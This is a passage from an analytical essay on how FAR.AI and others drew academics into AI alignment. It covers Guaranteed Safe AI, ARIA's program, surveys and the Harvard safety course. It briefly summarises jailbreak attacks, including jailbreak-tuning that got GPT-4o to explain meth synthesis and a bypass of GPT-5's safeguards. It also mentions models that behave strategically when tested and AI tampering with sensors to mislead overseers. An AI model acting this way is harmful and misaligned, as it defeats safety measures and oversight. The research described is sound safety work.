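Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This is right, but the tank example shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. This approach also requires knowing how likely the model is to be wrong, and someone who had overlooked the leaves would not have included them in that estimate.

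The second reply is that the most frightening AI scenarios involve a system that reliably carries out complicated plans. Such a system must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that people could read and audit those models. The paper itself says that an accurate model of human behavior would amount to an AGI, and that it is doubtful such a model could also be interpretable.

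It suggests getting around this by modeling what people might do, without predicting what they will do. The tank example similarly allowed any inflow up to 3 centimeters a minute, so nobody had to predict when the neighbors would run their baths. But if the model allows for too many possible behaviors, the verifier may reject every useful action.

The third reply, and the best, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down where others can criticize them. An engineer who reads that drain failures are independent may well think of leaves. But a test on the real tank can reveal a problem that nobody wrote down, which this reply doesn't account for. The authors recommend using both a world model and testing, along with monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup. For the tank, that backup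 could be a second drain that opens at 97 centimeters.

A long forum exchange under *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came closest to identifying the central issue. A critic gave the example of an AI that writes software. To approve safe code and reject code with a hidden security flaw, the world model would have to distinguish between them, which might take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. A more cautious verifier wouldn't help, because it would reject all code.

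A defender answered that the model only has to cover what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a certain size without modeling the climate, and a detailed model of the human body might be enough to prove that a new drug is harmless. The critic replied that people can already check the bridge with ordinary tools. The framework has to work where those tools fail, and the critic expected the world model to need real intelligence in those cases.

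The defender's argument is stronger for machines with narrow jobs, while the critic's is stronger for a general assistant that talks to millions of people about anything. One of the paper's authors later wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which called Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques the two most substantive.

### Harms that the specification misses

Even a perfect world model wouldn't tell the verifier what counts as harm. In ARIA's program, Dalrymple offered this sample specification:

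P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Comparing the AI with doing nothing is sensible because it avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway. The hard part is deciding what counts as harm. The position paper uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts.

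If developers use a measurable substitute for harm, they run into Goodhart's law, as they do with reward models. Dalrymple and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring that an AI be able to satisfy a specification completely. A chatbot trained on a reward model can always try for a higher score, but a controller that meets the tank's limit gains nothing by meeting it more thoroughly, so it has one less reason to exploit errors in the measure. However, nothing stops the AI from causing a harm that the specification leaves out if that is the quickest way to do its job.

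The position paper also suggests using several specifications at once and having AI systems search for gaps in them. It points out that nearly every approach to AI safety requires specifying what the AI should do.

Their most convincing answer is to start with tasks that are easy to specify, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right password. These would be valuable even if the larger plan fails. Other tasks soon get complicated. Goldhaber told The Cognitive Revolution that a self-driving car should almost never cross a double yellow line, but should do so to avoid a person in the road.

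An explicit specification also lets the public debate specific safety requirements. A regulator could object to the 1 in 10,000 figure or to the definition of harm, which is much harder to do when a company has only trained its model to behave well.

### Britain's £59 million program

ARIA has made the largest investment in these ideas, with £59 million for Safeguarded AI. The program was originally meant to build a language for world models and proofs, train AI controllers that a verifier could check, and try them on real problems such as balancing a power grid. Dalrymple hoped success would persuade countries and companies to use powerful AI only with such verification. By the plan's estimates, this required making superhuman AI safe to release in under 15 years and, in the meantime, earning more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn.

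ARIA has since given up much of this plan. In November 2025 it canceled the part that would have trained the AI controllers. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because ordinary AI progress would probably soon supply many of the same abilities. Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants, and its chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

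Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. The program's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million meant for training AI into tools for modeling and proof. It also says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The current web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects can finish. The team on one of these existing projects interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

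ARIA chose cybersecurity because AI is making attacks easier and because results come faster in software. An American military program had already set a good precedent by showing that verified software on a helicopter could withstand sustained attacks. The choice also fits the critics' argument, because a program follows rules that people wrote, so its world model can be nearly complete, whereas a power grid depends on weather and customers.

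The position paper was right that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs, which AI systems now do very well. This progress does less to answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because a better prover doesn't make the model it starts from more accurate. Ammann seems to recognize this, writing that as proofs get easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. ARIA is therefore also funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions. The program ends in late 2027.

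### The summit and the newer papers

The group met again at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on March 8 and 9, 2025. Seven of the nine listed speakers had signed the position paper. Ammann and Goldhaber organized the summit with Evan Miyazono, who runs a nonprofit that builds AI tools for writing specifications. FAR.AI neither organized nor sponsored it, and Goldhaber had left for the Future of Life Foundation. So the group could continue without FAR.AI, as one would want from an incubated project. It also had a newsletter and a mailing list, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a researcher who later joined ARIA was developing a benchmark called SafePlanBench.

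In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI under their strict definitions. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. This limits what anyone can guarantee about a fully general system, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee for the tank controller, which doesn't have to match people at everything and is allowed to fail once in a million days.

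Ammann includes the position paper in a reading list with several recent academic papers. Some describe training a neural network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One standard kind assigns a number to every state of a machine. If the number always falls as the machine runs, the machine must settle down, and a checker can confirm this without knowing where the numbers came from.

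These papers show that the field is active, but they are weak evidence that the position paper changed it. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the position paper, was already publishing on such certificates in 2021. Another paper on the list, about models that prove their own answers correct, was published at NeurIPS in 2025 but first appeared in May 2024, the same month as the position paper.

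## Whether academics changed the problems they work on

Academics have followed up on parts of FAR.AI's work, but they rarely say they took up a problem because of FAR.AI. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Where the problem came from | What FAR.AI supplied | What academics did next | The reason they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Perez and co-organizers, at NYU and elsewhere | Staff, fundraising, prize payments | Wrote test questions, then tried the tasks on newer models | They cite the prize, mostly for its name and its tasks |
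| Attacks on Go programs | Gleave's doctoral research at Berkeley | Engineers and management | Built a Go network that copes better with rings | They want a stronger Go program |
| Forum ideas as papers | Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Researchers, help with writing and review | Studied planning in Sokoban with a FAR.AI co-author | They want to know how planning emerges |
| San Francisco workshop | Forum arguments and company research | Little or nothing | Barak joined OpenAI and taught a safety course | None stated |
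| Later workshops | The speakers' own research | The program, invitations and introductions | Some helped plan further workshops | They praise the meetings without mentioning a change of topic |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Research plans the authors already had | Coordination and a meeting | Wrote a joint position paper | They credit the summit at Bletchley Park |

The last column is weak evidence either way. Researchers thank funders and colleagues in their papers, but they seldom explain how they chose the problem. A professor who heard a talk in Vienna and gave a student a related project a year later would have no reason to mention the talk.

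In the fall of 2025, a university course on trustworthy AI assigned *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a class on definitions, along with an article by Jeannette Wing, one of the paper's authors. So the paper has reached students outside the group that wrote it, but reading it for one class doesn't mean they work on the problem.

FAR.AI's *Events* page has testimonials from Dragan, Knox and Bengio, but no survey results. Bengio credits FAR.AI's conferences with supporting "coordinated global action on AI safety research". None of the three mentions starting a new line of research because of a workshop.

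### Asking researchers months later

The most useful survey predates the workshops. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who later worked on FAR.AI's workshops, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

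Gates asked the researchers to judge two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied, according to Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. About 42 of those who replied (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on the beliefs of the 15 people who didn't reply or whom Gates didn't contact, it would have had one on the beliefs of about 43% of the whole group.

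These numbers are surprisingly high for an hour's conversation, but there are good reasons not to rely on them too heavily. Gates conducted the interviews and also asked the yes-or-no questions about them, so some people may have said yes to be polite. A yes also doesn't show which way someone's beliefs moved. A researcher who came away thinking the arguments were worse than expected could truthfully have reported a lasting effect. And Gates had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have changed their beliefs that year without an interview. However, ChatGPT can't explain the result, since it came out a couple of months after the follow-up.

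The 15% is more relevant to FAR.AI than the 51%, because it concerns what people did. But the question covered any new action at work, which could be as small as reading a few papers. None of the people who took action had told Gates that they would be interested in working on alignment. This may be partly because Gates put that question to only about 55 people, often skipping those who seemed unsympathetic. Still, it suggests that enthusiasm during a conversation is a poor guide to what someone does afterward, so the mood at a workshop may be a poor guide too. Saying "I changed my mind" was a better sign, and had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later.

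Thirteen people said they might work on alignment, but nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Gates concluded that researchers were really asking whether there was an alignment project close to what they already did. Those who weren't interested often said they had other priorities or would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

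This supports FAR.AI's decision to offer academics concrete problems. It also suggests that most academics who take up alignment will stay close to their old subject, which makes any change harder to see.

### Five speakers from San Francisco

The San Francisco workshop was the first in the series, so its speakers have had the longest time to change direction. That makes them a good group for checking whether two days of talks about AI takeover can redirect a professor's research. Five of the university speakers were Barak, Scott Niekum, Vincent Conitzer, Zico Kolter and Ellie Pavlick. They are a biased sample, since the organizers presumably invited people who already had something to say. They also can't show much about FAR.AI's influence, because it probably had little to do with that meeting.

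Niekum was already working on alignment. At the workshop he spoke about learning goals from human preferences. In 2021 he had published *Value Alignment Verification* with Dragan and Daniel Brown, who also spoke in San Francisco. The paper is about how a person could check whether a robot has the right goals by asking it only a few questions. By 2025 Niekum was working on ways to train language models on human feedback while keeping the chance of harmful answers below a chosen limit. Like much of the field, he had moved from robots to chatbots, but he was still studying how a machine can learn what people want.

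Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon already existed when he presented it in his talk, and he had studied voting and game theory for about two decades. In 2024 he led a position paper, co-written with Russell and others, on using the theory of voting to combine feedback from people who disagree. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper arguing that testers should expect AI systems to behave strategically during tests. Cotra had made a similar argument in San Francisco, and her talk may have helped. But a game theorist would probably have considered what happens when the subject of a test has its own interests even without the workshop.

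Kolter, also at Carnegie Mellon, kept working on adversarial robustness, the subject he knew best, but applied it to new systems. In 2018 and 2019 he had helped develop ways to prove that small changes to an image can't fool a neural network. Five months after the workshop, he and his colleagues found strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots answer forbidden requests when added to them. They used models that anyone could download to find the strings, which often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots too. This work got a lot of attention as AI safety research.

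Some of Kolter's later work is further from his early research. In 2024 he joined OpenAI's board and became chair of its safety committee. *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, describes an attempt to make a model safer by changing the text it first learns from, instead of correcting the model later.

Pavlick, at Brown, had spent years studying whether language models represent meaning as people do, which was also the subject of her talk. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $20 million to an institute she leads that works on trustworthy AI assistants, beginning with mental health. This is a substantial new direction, but it concerns the safety of people who use chatbots and has little to do with the takeover scenarios she heard about in San Francisco.

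### Barak's move into AI safety

Of the five, Barak changed his research the most. Until about 2019 he worked mainly on cryptography, quantum computing and the limits of what computers can do efficiently. He then turned to the theory of deep learning. In 2023 he won a grant for work on the safety of generative AI, and in January 2024 he joined OpenAI, where he now works on alignment.

Barak's papers changed too. *Deliberative Alignment*, which he co-wrote at OpenAI, trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. He also co-wrote, with Zaremba and others, the study on whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack. He says on his home page that his focus in recent years has been the foundations of machine learning and the safety of AI.

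This is a real change of topic, but the workshop is only one of several possible causes. Barak's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the meeting among many invited talks, as "OpenAI workshop on AI Alignment". It also lists a "Workshop on AI alignment" in December 2023, the month of the New Orleans meeting, but names no organizer. He doesn't connect either one to his choice of research.

He was also interested in the subject before he went to San Francisco. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, posted three months earlier, Barak and Edelman doubted the takeover scenario but also offered safety researchers advice. They distinguished three ways to deal with bad actors: preventing them from doing harm, deterring them, and giving them better values. They thought safety researchers had concentrated on values because those researchers assumed a powerful AI would defeat prevention and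 deterrence. Barak and Edelman wanted more work on prevention, such as software with a proof that nobody can hack it, since that also protects against human criminals. Barak had worked on dangerous technology even earlier, co-writing a 2014 *Nature* paper on how inspectors could confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it was built.

He already knew people at OpenAI, too, so the company would not have needed a workshop to find him. In 2019 he and Sutskever were both co-authors on a well-known paper about cases where larger neural networks do worse before they do better.

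The most specific way the workshop could have helped is by telling Barak about a source of funding. Later that year, he and two colleagues won a grant for *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety* from the NSF program that Hendrycks had told the audience about. Barak may have first heard of the program in San Francisco. But the NSF advertises its programs to every computer science department in the country, and he had just written a long essay on AI risk, so he would probably have noticed this one anyway.

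### A safety course at Harvard

Barak's teaching may affect more researchers than his own change of topic. In the fall of 2025 he taught Harvard's first course on AI safety, which was also open to MIT students. To apply, students had to reproduce a version of a recent finding called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Barak offered to reimburse up to $40 of computing costs, which shows how cheap some alignment experiments have become.

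The schedule for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) covers several subjects from the workshops, including jailbreaks, interpretability and scheming. The readings on scheming include Carlsmith's report on AI systems that fake good behavior and the paper on goal misgeneralization that Krueger co-wrote. A Harvard professor was assigning Carlsmith's writing three years after it had been one of the least popular choices in Gates and Burns's survey.

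Students ran experiments for the lectures and did their own research projects. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) page includes a project on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated text. For example, a model with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers. The students studied how this happens both when developers train a model on such text and when they only put it in a prompt.

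The course had 65 students. In Harvard's evaluation (2025), 35 of them gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students had to do a research project to get in, so they were probably already keen. Barak (2026) has since taught it again, with guests including John Schulman on reward hacking and Carlini on AI's abilities in cybersecurity. One sophomore who wrote up a lecture was already researching how the strength of an attack affects whether a chatbot resists it.

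FAR.AI can claim little credit for this. Carlini and Hobbhahn lectured in the 2025 course and have both spoken at Alignment Workshops, but they are prominent researchers whom Barak could easily have found by other means. Of the ten guest lecturers on the schedule that year, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind and two at nonprofits. The companies evidently mattered much more to the course than any workshop organizer did. Barak warned students about his conflict of interest, and said he would count it as a success if they went to work on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

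### ChatGPT, jobs and grants

ChatGPT came out before the first workshop, so it could also explain any change in academic research after 2022. When the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which works on robotics, announced a new safety project, it gave the spread of unreliable chatbots as one reason the field needed ways to make AI safe. Professors could also watch their own students using ChatGPT, which was a stronger demonstration than any workshop could provide.

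Senior scientists also began warning the public. In March 2023, Bengio and Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and started speaking about the danger of AI taking control. Later that month, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When professors came to New Orleans that December, two of the most cited researchers in their field had already publicly called the problem serious.

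AI companies were hiring academics for safety work even before ChatGPT. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. He cited GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as reasons for rethinking what the future would look like, and admitted that he didn't yet know what his own field could contribute to alignment. He gave a short talk at the San Francisco workshop the following February, so someone looking only at the list of speakers could easily think the workshop had persuaded him to work on safety. Similarly, Grosse had presented his work on influence functions in San Francisco ten months before he presented it in New Orleans.

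A job at a company gives an academic access to the largest models and to far more computing power than a university can afford. It can also be part-time, as Barak's is. For a mid-career theorist, such a job is a much stronger inducement to change problems than a good conversation at a workshop.

The NSF put $10.9 million into the first round of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The round funded 11 projects with grants averaging about $1 million, twice the size of a typical NSF grant in computer science. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program.

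Academics could also get money directly. Open Philanthropy lists $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin, $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, and $615,000 for a project at the University of Illinois. The Illinois project uses zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, to let outsiders audit an AI system without seeing its secrets. A cryptographer can work on that problem without learning a new field, and Gates's interviews would lead one to expect this kind of small change of topic. Schmidt Sciences also funds a project described in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* as a step toward a "Cautious Scientist AI", the idea Bengio had been developing in his keynotes.

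These grants and FAR.AI's workshops are hard to treat as competing explanations, though, because some of the same people were involved in both. Open Philanthropy paid for the New Orleans workshop and helped fund the NSF program. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, spoke in San Francisco and helped arrange the program. A professor who attended a workshop and then won a safety grant may have responded to one funder's plan to draw academics into the field, and FAR.AI was one part of that plan.

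The NSF program soon had its own community, whose members met about safety without FAR.AI. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a one-day workshop for the program's researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. It traces the program back to concern about robots and other autonomous machines. Safety for a robot can have a definite meaning, such as never hitting a person. The report treats the safety of a chatbot, or of an AI system that recommends medical treatments, as equally important but less well defined. Some of the "AI safety" researchers whom the program funded were therefore engineers who had worked on safe control systems for years, and they count as new arrivals only because the term "AI safety" now covers their work.

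Counts of papers have the same problem. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that leading AI conferences accepted 1,278 papers on responsible AI in 2024, up 29% from 992 in 2023. But "responsible AI" includes fairness and privacy, which were popular academic subjects long before most professors had heard of alignment. The conferences were also growing. NeurIPS accepted about 25% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so responsible AI's share of all research may have grown little or not at all. The increase means more people are doing this work, but it isn't evidence that the typical academic's priorities have changed.

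### FAR.AI's own grants to academics

FAR.AI can now change what academics study more directly, by paying them. It reports on its *Grantmaking* page that Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to fund other people's research. That is about 72 times the grant for the New Orleans workshop, and enough to support 120 American doctoral students for a year.

The page names four recipients:

- Nicholas Tomlin, at UC Berkeley, for explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go.
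- Wenbo Guo, at UC Santa Barbara, for automated tests that attack language models both during and after training.
- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, for making alignment harder to undo with jailbreaks or further training.
- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, for a broad study of robustness that includes poisoned training data, stolen models and prompt injection.

Grants are easier to trace than conversations, and FAR.AI can say that it paid for this work, but it is less certain that the money changed anyone's direction. Tramèr had been publishing on how to steal models since 2016, and Tomlin had already studied how Go programs represent the game. FAR.AI only considers researchers whom trusted experts nominate, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. Experts will naturally nominate people with a record in the area. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but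 it favors academics who have already chosen the problem. FAR.AI plans to invite public proposals, which would give it a better chance of reaching people who haven't.

### The streetlight objection

If FAR.AI, the companies and the funders do bring many academics into alignment, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, might not welcome it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

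Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines a newcomer, Alice, who works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The problem is hard when someone, perhaps the AI itself, has tampered with the sensors people would use to check the report. After a few months Alice correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which is right. He soon has some small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks these don't help with any problem that matters, but Bob stays because he feels he is making progress and funders can see his results.

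A field can shift quickly toward easy problems if people give up on hard ones more often, even if nobody decides that the easy problems are more important. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of those on hard problems give up but only 20% of those on easy ones do. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94% of the field is working on easy problems.

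He adds two more causes. AI companies prefer theories of safety that allow them to keep building. Individual researchers also flinch from problems they can't see how to approach, and find a reason to work on something simpler, such as its usefulness for near-term systems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He is therefore open to bringing in academics, but he says a doctorate in machine learning doesn't give people the skills he wants, which would rule out most of the people FAR.AI has been inviting.

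The selection argument is strong, and conference review strengthens it, because a student who spends a year on sensor tampering may have nothing to submit. The FAR.AI projects that academics took up are also consistent with the argument. Academics used the prize's ready-made tasks and FAR.AI's attacks on Go programs, and in the Sokoban research they studied planning in a network that could not deceive anyone.

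However, the argument shows only that a problem's popularity is poor evidence of its value. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he mostly assumes they aren't and links to other essays that argue this. One reviewer of the post on LessWrong answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". A problem worth 100 that you have a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving has an expected value of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a problem worth only 5 that you have a 1 in 10 chance of solving. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of new researchers, and repeated a point from the comments that most work in any field is bad, but a few people do good work anyway.

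Another reviewer found the essay insightful but disliked its picture of alignment as one big problem that everyone should work on directly. The reviewer thought people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity. Most academic science works roughly this way, and interpretability research often has too.

Barak makes the best case for academics working on measurable problems. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he writes that AI researchers have repeatedly found that once they can measure something, they can improve it. He acknowledges that safety is harder to measure than most things, because it can depend on a system's worst behavior, or on "cheating" that nobody has defined precisely, so he spends much of the course on measurement. He also wants students to ask whether each problem and solution will get better or worse as AI systems grow. Asking this discourages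 people from fixing flaws that the next model won't have, which partly guards against choosing problems just because they are easy to measure.

Universities are well suited to this kind of work. An academic can publish a test that makes every company look bad, and a student can run many of the experiments for little money. But adversarial robustness is a counterexample to Barak's rule. Academics are drawn to problems they can measure, whether or not a solution is within reach, and researchers have had clear measurements of robustness for more than a decade, with the disappointing results that Carlini described in Vienna.

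The disagreement therefore depends on whether work on measurable problems ever leads to the harder ones. Hobbhahn's measurements of how often models detect that they are being tested are at least one encouraging example, because they are a first step on the problem Cotra raised in San Francisco, which had seemed hard to measure.

Tomlin's project is a bet on a similar step. Superhuman Go programs have existed for years, and experts can test an explanation of a move by playing it out on the board, whereas nobody yet has a superhuman scientist whose reasoning people need to check. If researchers can't get a useful explanation from a Go program, they have little reason to expect one from a system that designs drugs or writes most of a company's code.

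## FAR.AI's readers and those of forum-first organizations

Two other organizations already worked roughly like the separate research community Wentworth wanted. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now in Berkeley, in 2000, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Both organizations wrote mostly for people already worried about AI. Like FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks runs, tried to reach academics.

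### Who sees a result first

In 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default. He wanted researchers to think through confusing questions without having to write up every step for outsiders, and he worried that some results might help people build dangerous AI. A few colleagues were therefore the first readers of a MIRI result, and often the only ones. MIRI posted much of what it did release on the forums, where people could argue for claims that nobody could test yet.

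ARC was more open. It released its first major report, on eliciting latent knowledge, as a long online document in December 2021 and announced it on the Alignment Forum. The report works like a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an AI to report what it knows, and a breaker describes a situation where the method would fail. Suppose the AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera, and the builder proposes rewarding answers that people agree with. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to say whatever someone watching the camera would believe. If a thief taped a photo of the diamond over the lens, the AI would report that the diamond was safe. Neither player has to run an experiment, and the builder must start over after one plausible counterexample.

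ARC then paid outsiders to act as builders. It received 197 proposals in January and February 2022, and its staff judged them and awarded $274,000. The Inverse Scaling Prize drew half as many entries and paid out about a fifth as much, but it required experimental results, whereas ARC required only an argument.

CAIS has put much more of its work through conference review. In 2023 ICML published a benchmark by Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and others that scores language models on how much power they seek, and how often they deceive, while playing 134 text adventure games. The benchmark gave students interested in power-averseness a ready-made way to measure it. CAIS has also addressed the public directly, by organizing the 2023 statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed.

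FAR.AI names three ways of sharing results on its *Research* page: peer-reviewed papers, partnerships with government AI safety institutes, and tests it runs for AI companies. Only the papers are mainly for academics. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5 before release, it found a way past all of the model's real-time safeguards and told OpenAI first. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) says that OpenAI fixed the problem before releasing the model and that FAR.AI would publish more after a waiting period.

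| Organization | First readers | Main judges | Speed | Claims that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Colleagues, then forum readers | Colleagues and commenters | Days for an essay; private work may never appear | Arguments about systems nobody has built, and some proofs |
| ARC | Forum readers | Its own staff and commenters | Days | Proposals and counterexamples, later theorems |
| CAIS | ML researchers | Conference reviewers | Days for a preprint, months for review | Benchmarks, attacks and defenses |
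| FAR.AI | ML researchers, or the company whose model it tested | Reviewers, companies and officials | The same, plus any delay for a company to fix a flaw | Measured failures and attempts to fix them |

The groups overlap more than the table suggests. FAR.AI posted *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* on both the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and described itself in a job advertisement, *Operations Manager* (2022), as supporting "the AI alignment research community". It still posts summaries of its papers on the forums. MIRI and ARC have also written papers. MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It is more than 100 pages long, and a short version appeared in 2017 at TARK, a small conference on reasoning about knowledge. In 2025 ICLR published a paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob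 Hilton of ARC on estimating how often a language model will produce an output too rare to find by sampling.

They also listen to each other. According to *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI's weekly seminar has hosted Hilton and MIRI's Aaron Scher, and Scher spoke about a proposed treaty on superintelligence.

FAR.AI and ARC differ mainly in what they publish first. ARC tends to publish an argument and later writes a paper about whichever part it can prove or test, while FAR.AI tends to write the paper first and then explain on a forum why alignment researchers should care.

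### Waiting for reviewers, or talking to friends

Conference review is slow, but preprints make the delay much less harmful. FAR.AI's work on "jailbreak-tuning" is a good example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, and jailbreak-tuning trains a model further on examples that contain one. *2024 Year in Review* says researchers thought of the attack one morning, built it that afternoon, and had GPT-4o explaining how to make meth by evening.

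FAR.AI published the attack on its website in October 2024. EMNLP accepted a fuller study about a year later, by which time FAR.AI had found that newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, were still almost completely vulnerable. The delay matters less to readers, who could already learn about the attack online, than to a student who needs an accepted paper to get a job. It gives that student a reason to prefer problems that will still seem new a year later.

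On October 1, 2026, arXiv made preprints slightly harder to post by limiting each person to two submissions a month, with at most three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

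Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people do. The complaint is fair, but Avasthi also reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, and someone has to screen them.

The cap itself should hardly affect FAR.AI. It released 12 papers in 2024, which one employee could post in six months under the new rule. The rule counts rejected submissions but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large teams to divide submissions among their members. Prolific researchers who work alone are the most likely to be affected.

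An earlier change could matter more for alignment. The Decoder reports that arXiv tightened its rules on computer science review articles and position papers, but not on ordinary research papers. Avasthi says review articles and position papers now have to pass peer review first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, appeared on arXiv in May 2024, months before a reviewer's decision could have been expected. Today it would probably have to wait, or appear on a forum or its authors' own websites. New problems often reach academics through papers that argue for a research direction, so this rule makes the academic route worse at the stage where alignment researchers need it most.

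The best argument for the forums is that conferences select for the wrong skills. In *AGI Ruin*, a forum post from June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people have to align a superintelligence correctly on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Most science depends on failing many times. He added that researchers who excel in fields with quick feedback may do less well without it, and that they chose those fields partly because their talent would be easy to see there. If he is right, a list of ICML papers is weak evidence that someone can work on the hardest part of alignment, and FAR.AI has been inviting many people on the strength of such lists.

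Christiano replied on the forum two weeks later. He agreed that people must succeed the first time it really counts, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. FAR.AI's Go research supports him. The losses in Go harmed nobody, and they taught researchers that a defense can look solid until someone trains a new attacker against it. Yudkowsky's point about talent is harder to answer, since nobody has a good way to recognize a person who can solve a problem without feedback, and forum votes aren't obviously better at this than reviewers.

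The exchange shows that forums can produce expert criticism quickly. Christiano, a leading expert on the subject, wrote a detailed, critical reply to Yudkowsky's post in two weeks. A conference would have taken months and almost certainly rejected the post for having no results. But the two had been arguing for years and both already took the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, so neither had to defend that assumption, which an ML reviewer would have questioned immediately.

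Posting on a forum also brings quick feedback only when somebody replies. FAR.AI's launch post on the EA Forum got three comments, according to the forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)* page, and a long research update that it posted there the next year got none.

Gleave argues for reaching a wider group in a September 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*. He says a small research team usually can't take an idea from invention to use without a field of researchers around it. Many safety nonprofits, he says, pick one niche and try to hand off their results, but nobody is there to take them and "the baton just gets dropped".

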